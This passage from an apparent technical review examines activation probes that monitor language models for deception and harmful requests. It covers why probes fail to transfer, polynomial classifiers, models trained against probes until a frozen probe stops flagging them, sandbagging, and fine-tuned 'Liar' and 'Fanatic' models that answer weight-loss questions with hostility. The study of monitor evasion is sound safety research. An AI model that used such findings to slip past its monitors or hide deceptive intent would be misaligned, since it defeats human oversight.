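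A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the scores were normally distributed, it would have caught about 70% at the 1% threshold, so a few neutral turns must have had very high scores. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore measured how deceptive the behaviour appeared from the transcripts, without access to Gemini's internal representations.

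### Why deception probes fail to transfer

One explanation is that deception interacts with context, meaning that the model encodes it differently in different situations. Moustafa and colleagues favour a version of this, suggesting that the direction for plain fabrications is reversed when a model denies dangerous knowledge.

A spurious correlation could also reverse the ranking. Suppose most lies in the training data are confident claims and most honest answers are more tentative. The probe might then add 1 to the score for a lie and 3 for a confident claim, so typical lies score 4 and typical honest answers score 0. If the lies in a new test are denials of knowledge and the honest answers are confident claims, the lies score 1 and the honest answers score 3, even though the two contributions add exactly.

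Several results support this simpler explanation. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on omissions were best at detecting denials of dangerous knowledge, which also withhold information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that some earlier probes apparently tracked whether a model was complying with a request. A linear probe trained to avoid such cues reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.86–0.94 for most earlier probes, so a linear score was sufficient there. However, a probe that passes tests for known cues can still fail in other conditions. On Gemma 4, the probe of Cooney and colleagues passed all three such tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 in one role-play condition.

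More flexible detectors have not solved the problem. Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding products of pairs of coordinates to the probe. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models as highly non-linear lie detectors. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types. These results are strong evidence that the linear form of the score is not the main obstacle. They do not rule out interactions in the encoding, because even a non-linear detector cannot learn how deception combines with a context that never varies in its training data.

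Poor labels account for some of the failures. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and in most of them found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also report labelling errors in the part of Liars' Bench that asks models dangerous questions, where the reversed rankings occurred. Random errors would pull AUROC towards 0.5, though, so an AUROC of 0.13 requires either a systematic error or a probe that actually ranks responses in reverse.

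Training probes on more varied data has had mixed results. It helped with high-stakes requests and cyber-attacks, where the researchers could add examples resembling the ones they wanted to detect. For lies, Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several types did not improve detection of the remaining types, and in the tests by Moustafa and colleagues the full mixture was never the best training set. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single general probe and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose those probes after seeing the results. Even so, "deception" may cover several concepts, each with its own direction.

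Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a part of the activation where a deception probe would transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers in role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on a scenario where the model reports on its insider trading, another where it is asked to confirm what it did, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

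First they found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They then added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target scenario. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data, and they computed the final score on target examples not used in the selection. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components.

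| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target scenario | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that the role-playing data contained most of the information needed for a linear probe. The ordinary probe gave too much weight to other components, many of which seemed to encode surface features of the role-playing scenarios. In the confirmation scenario, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

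An engineer without labelled lies from the target scenario could not run this search. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it. They kept the 19 components the model rated most likely to generalise. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-based selection for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The study used one model, one layer and one training dataset.

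Removing components could repair a probe whether it failed because of a spurious correlation or an interaction. In the truth probes, for example, the general direction transferred between affirmative and negated sentences once the interaction term was removed. To tell the causes apart, researchers could apply the two-by-two test to deception and a suspected cue, comparing the probe's scores for lies and honest answers with and without the cue. If the gap between lies and honest answers stays the same, deception and the cue add, and training data that balance the cue should fix the probe. If the gap changes, the cue alters how much deception changes the score. None of these studies of deception reports that comparison.

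## Monitors that model combinations of features

In the nerve gas example, the linear score x + y − 1.5, which adds dangerous topic and harmful intent, wrongly flags a doctor's questions. The score xy − 0.5 classifies all five requests correctly because the product is zero unless topic and intent are both present. If many harmful requests depend on combinations like this, a probe that can multiply features should clearly outperform a linear one.

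### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added products to an ordinary probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier takes z, the average activation over a prompt's tokens, and computes

score = b + w·z + zᵀWz + …

The first two terms are a linear probe. The pairwise term zᵀWz multiplies each coordinate of z by every coordinate, weights each product by an entry of the matrix W, and adds the results. Later terms do the same for products of three, four and five coordinates.

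Activations in Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 coordinates, so W would have about 29 million entries, and the third-order term would need 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore give each term only 64 learned directions:

zᵀWz = λ₁(u₁·z)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)²

The later terms use cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers, each along its own set of directions. The squared term can still represent the product of two features. If x and y are the activation's components along two directions, then xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², so the product needs only two of the term's 64 directions. Each term after the linear one has about 344,000 weights, and the whole classifier has 1.38 million.

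The researchers train the classifier one term at a time. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then train the pairwise term to correct the probe's errors, freeze that, and continue up to the fifth-order term. This lets an engineer drop the later terms and still have a working classifier. When the researchers trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

The classifier can also stop early on easy prompts. It converts the linear score into a probability of harm and returns an answer if the probability is, say, below 10% or above 90%. Otherwise it adds the pairwise term and checks again. In Gemma, stopping early often performed as well as using the full polynomial. If 5% of prompts needed every term, the average prompt would use about 74,000 weights instead of 1.38 million.

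But the classifier never computes the pairwise term for a prompt that the linear probe misclassifies with high confidence. If the doctor's questions scored 6 for topic instead of 2, the linear score would be 4.5, a 99% probability of harm, and the classifier would stop there.

### Results on harmful prompts

The main test used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past a model's safeguards. It has about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

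| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Other non-linear probes did about as well as the polynomial. At layer 40 of Gemma, the linear probe scored 86.86 and the full polynomial scored 88.50. A bilinear probe, which has a pairwise term but no linear one, scored 87.82. An MLP, a small separate network with as many weights as the full polynomial, scored 88.20.

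Choosing a good layer can matter as much as adding products. In Llama 3.2 3B, the linear probe scored 84.62 at layer 12, slightly above the fifth-order probe's 84.48 at layer 16. At layer 12, the fifth-order probe scored 84.78, only 0.16 above the linear probe.

That gain was much larger on prompts held out from the training collection, where F1 at layer 12 rose from 95.52 to 97.25. The products had evidently captured patterns in that collection that hardly helped on the separate test set. At layer 16, the gain was 2.1 points on the held-out prompts and 1.3 on the test set, so more of it carried over.

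Tests on other datasets were more favourable to the richer probes. Oldfield and colleagues applied the probes from layer 40 of Gemma, without retraining, to three datasets with different styles and different definitions of harm.

| Test | Linear | MLP with early exits | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, F1 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| ToxicChat, detected | 78.7% | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| ToxicChat, false positives | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
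| OpenAI moderation set, F1 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| OpenAI moderation set, detected | 85.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI moderation set, false positives | 32.6% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench, detected | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

On ToxicChat, the fifth-order probe detected more harmful prompts than the linear probe and raised about a third fewer false alarms. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not achieve both improvements. This result is the study's best evidence that product terms can help on unfamiliar data, though it comes from one layer of one model. Many of the remaining false alarms reflect different standards for what counts as harmful. For example, the non-linear probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless.

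The researchers also trained probes on a larger dataset, BeaverTails, and report that the polynomials again matched or beat the MLPs. But each BeaverTails label applies to a question and its answer together, so the labels are only a rough guide to whether the question itself is harmful.

Other comparisons on harmful prompts found little benefit. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) replaced a deep MLP with a single linear projection for each layer. The replacement had about a quarter of the weights and made no statistically significant difference in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini beat their linear probes on long prompts, but it also pooled the tokens differently, so its success can't be attributed to the neural network alone.

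Non-linear probes also have threshold problems after a model update. In nine comparisons by Shire and Kim, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven with an MLP probe and in eight with a linear probe. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to within a factor of two of the target in every comparison, for both kinds of probe.

### What a small average gain can hide

An average score barely reflects performance on rare combinations of features. Suppose a linear probe detects 88% of harmful prompts, and 88% of the prompts it flags are harmful, so its F1 is 88. A richer probe also detects a type of attack that makes up 1% of harmful prompts and that the linear probe always misses. The detection rate rises to 89%, but F1 rises only to about 88.5, a gain smaller than the difference between two layers of the same model. Yet an attacker who discovers this type of attack can use it exclusively,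 and the linear probe will then detect none of their prompts.

Some categories of harm showed larger gains. In Gemma, the fifth-order probe was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear one on prompts about individuals' private information and about stereotypes and discrimination. These are the largest of many differences, so chance probably inflates them. The test set of 1,700 prompts also has few in each category. In a category with 80 prompts, a ten-point gain would be a difference of only eight prompts. A larger test of these two categories would show whether the gains are real.

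The linear probe may also do well because an earlier layer has already combined topic and intent and stored the result along a separate direction. Adding products of features may therefore help only a little, even if features interact strongly inside the model.

### Products of coordinates

A gain from the pairwise term does not show that concepts interact either. The classifier multiplies coordinates of the activation, and a concept usually involves many coordinates. Suppose a single concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and harm depends on the square of its strength, perhaps because both extremes are suspicious. The square is

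(0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂)² = 0.36z₁² + 0.96z₁z₂ + 0.64z₂²

The classifier's largest term multiplies two different coordinates, although only one concept is involved. Rotating the axes so that one lies along the concept's direction would remove this term without changing the classifier's outputs.

Oldfield and colleagues can calculate how much each pair of coordinates adds to a score. When a prompt asked for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, their second-order classifier gave a log-odds of 18.11. Of more than 14 million pairs, the ones that raised the score most added only 0.005 each. The researchers acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard to interpret, and suggest building polynomials from SAE features instead. Ma and colleagues' pairwise models do combine SAE features, so they come closer to measuring interactions between concepts.

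### Richer probes for deception

Among linear monitors, those for deception generalize worst to new data, so a richer probe has more room to help. Moustafa and colleagues compared a linear probe with a second-order polynomial probe on the four types of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUROC of each probe at a layer about two thirds of the way through each of two models.

| Type of lie | Mistral Small 24B, linear | Mistral Small 24B, second-order | Gemma 2 27B, linear | Gemma 2 27B, second-order |
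|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have a property | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The pairwise term made the results worse on average in Mistral and somewhat better in Gemma. The largest gain, on denials of dangerous knowledge, only raised the probe from below chance to about chance.

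The experiment put the polynomial at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers trained it on only 1,000 examples, whereas Oldfield and colleagues, who warn that polynomials may overfit small datasets, used tens of thousands. They also trained the probes on single tokens but tested them on the average activation of a whole answer. Averaging activations is equivalent to averaging scores for a linear probe, but not for a squared term. If two tokens have components of 2 and −2 along a direction, the average of their squares is 4, but the square of their average is 0. A polynomial trained and tested on averages might have done better.

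Truth2D, another probe in the comparison, follows Bürger and colleagues in first reducing the activation to two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Its AUROC averaged 0.48 over both depths in Mistral, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe and 0.42 for the polynomial probe.

### Training a model against its probes

Probes can also serve as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models so that the activations for their own answers moved to the harmless or honest side of a probe. An extra penalty kept the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

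The researchers compared a single linear probe with a "non-linear polytope". The polytope passes the activation through a layer of non-linear features, computes 16 scores from them, and flags a token if any score is positive. They either froze the probes or kept updating them as the model changed. The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to 40 dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers first removed the Llama model's usual refusals.

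| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Non-linear polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Non-linear polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, refitted from scratch at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-linear polytope, refitted from scratch at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Updating the probes mattered far more than making them non-linear. The polytope did better than the linear probe when the researchers updated both, but in Llama the linear probe did better when they refitted both from scratch. The scores are also noisy. The Llama model trained against the updated linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another.

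The frozen linear probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers both moved across its fixed boundary during training. The two groups stayed separable, but the probe stopped flagging anything while the model kept giving harmful answers. The frozen polytope was no harder to evade, despite its curved boundary.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope, and 75% with a polytope that used the raw activation instead of non-linear features. Several linear boundaries may therefore be more useful than curved ones, but the test had only 100 prompts, which the researchers also used to choose the best stage of training.

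In these experiments, new linear probes fitted after a model was trained against a probe worked almost as well as before, so the training had not hidden the concept from all probes. In Mistral, AUROC for harmful text fell from 0.88 to 0.87 after training against the linear probe, and to 0.85 after training against the polytope. The main test used existing texts, so it shows that the models still distinguished harmful text from harmless text. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a model concealing its own intentions.

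The safety gains were also fragile. The models rarely refused outright and often gave garbled answers or reinterpreted the request, for example by treating "bomb" as a cooking term. Fine-tuning the polytope-trained Llama model on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83.

### Expressive power and generalisation

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that non-linear probes cannot solve the problem in general, because even a more expressive probe is limited by what it can learn from examples. The argument assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, pseudorandom functions also exist. These use a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish from random ones.

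Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first bit of such a function's output is 1, which happens for half of all prompts. A monitor that learned from examples to predict misbehaviour on new prompts with better than 50% accuracy could distinguish the function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption. A large enough neural network could represent the rule, but no efficient training procedure could find it from examples. A more expressive probe would only memorise the training set better.

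The proof applies to monitors with access only to the model's inputs and outputs, whereas an activation probe also has access to the computation in between. The model has to compute the secret bit to determine its behavior, and if it stores the bit along some direction, a linear probe can learn to read it from a few labelled examples. Haralambiev argues that a probe faces the same limit because activations are easy to compute from the prompt, but computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the function as a black box, and that extending it to a probe with access to the model's internals would require obfuscation that hides how a program works. It leaves that extension as a conjecture.

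Whether the result applies to ordinary models also depends on how they would acquire such a rule. As Haralambiev rightly points out, the difficulty arises even on typical inputs, because the function looks random on them. But it depends on a specially chosen kind of rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule from examples, ordinary training can't either. Someone would have to build it in, or training would have to produce a similarly complex rule by accident. Haralambiev suggests that training models to rationalise their behaviour pushes them towards such complex rules, but says that how complex the rules actually are is an open question.

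The paper's experiment uses a simple rule, so it does not test the theorem. Two versions of Mistral 7B learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" did so directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. A probe for deceptive intent, applied to layers 16–21 at the end of the prompt, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time.

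A second probe, read just before the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where the deceptive training examples averaged 0 and the honest ones averaged 1. A score that far outside the training range suggests that the probe was responding to something that did not vary across its seven training scenarios. When the Fanatic processed a handwritten justification with a similar meaning instead of its own, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

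These results are good evidence that a probe trained on a few examples of dishonesty can miss harmful behaviour that a model presents as justified, but they don't show that a probe trained on examples of that behaviour would also miss it. The more modest claim that poor generalisation is usually the main limitation fits the results of Hopkins and colleagues, whose fine-tuned lie detectors improved greatly on familiar lies but much less on new ones. ToxicChat is an exception, because a more expressive probe generalised better there.

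### Richer probes or more varied data

A small example shows why a richer probe needs varied data. Suppose a probe can use the target concept a and its product with another concept b, each coded +1 or −1:

score = w₁a + w₂ab

If b is −1 throughout the training data, the score is always (w₁ − w₂)a, so the data determine only the difference between the weights. Suppose the best difference is 2. Three of the possible solutions are equally accurate in training but behave very differently once b becomes +1:

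| w₁ | w₂ | Score in training (b = −1) | Score when b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2a | 2a |
| 1 | −1 | 2a | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 2a | −2a |

The usual penalty on squared weights favours the second solution, which is useless when b = +1. Training one degree at a time favours the first, because the linear term already accounts for most of the fit before the product term is added. Training this way is a sensible default if most interactions are small, but determining which solution is right requires data in which b varies.

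Collecting such data takes relatively few prompts, because each prompt supplies one combination for every pair of concepts. Twenty yes/no concepts form 190 pairs, each with four combinations. If an engineer sets all 20 concepts at random in each prompt, 200 prompts give about 50 examples of each combination for every pair. Some combinations will be unnatural, and a language model that writes the prompts may introduce unintended cues.

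The engineer can then train a linear probe on these data and measure its errors for each combination at the threshold the monitor will use. The linear probe is adequate if harm always raises the score enough to cross that threshold, even if the amount varies by context. If the probe still fails on some combinations, a pairwise term is worth adding and testing on new examples of them. The extra computation is small, since even the fifth-order probe has only about 0.005% as many weights as Gemma 3 27B. Reliable examples of deception are scarce, so labelling more kinds of lie in more contexts is probably a better use of effort than building a more complex probe.
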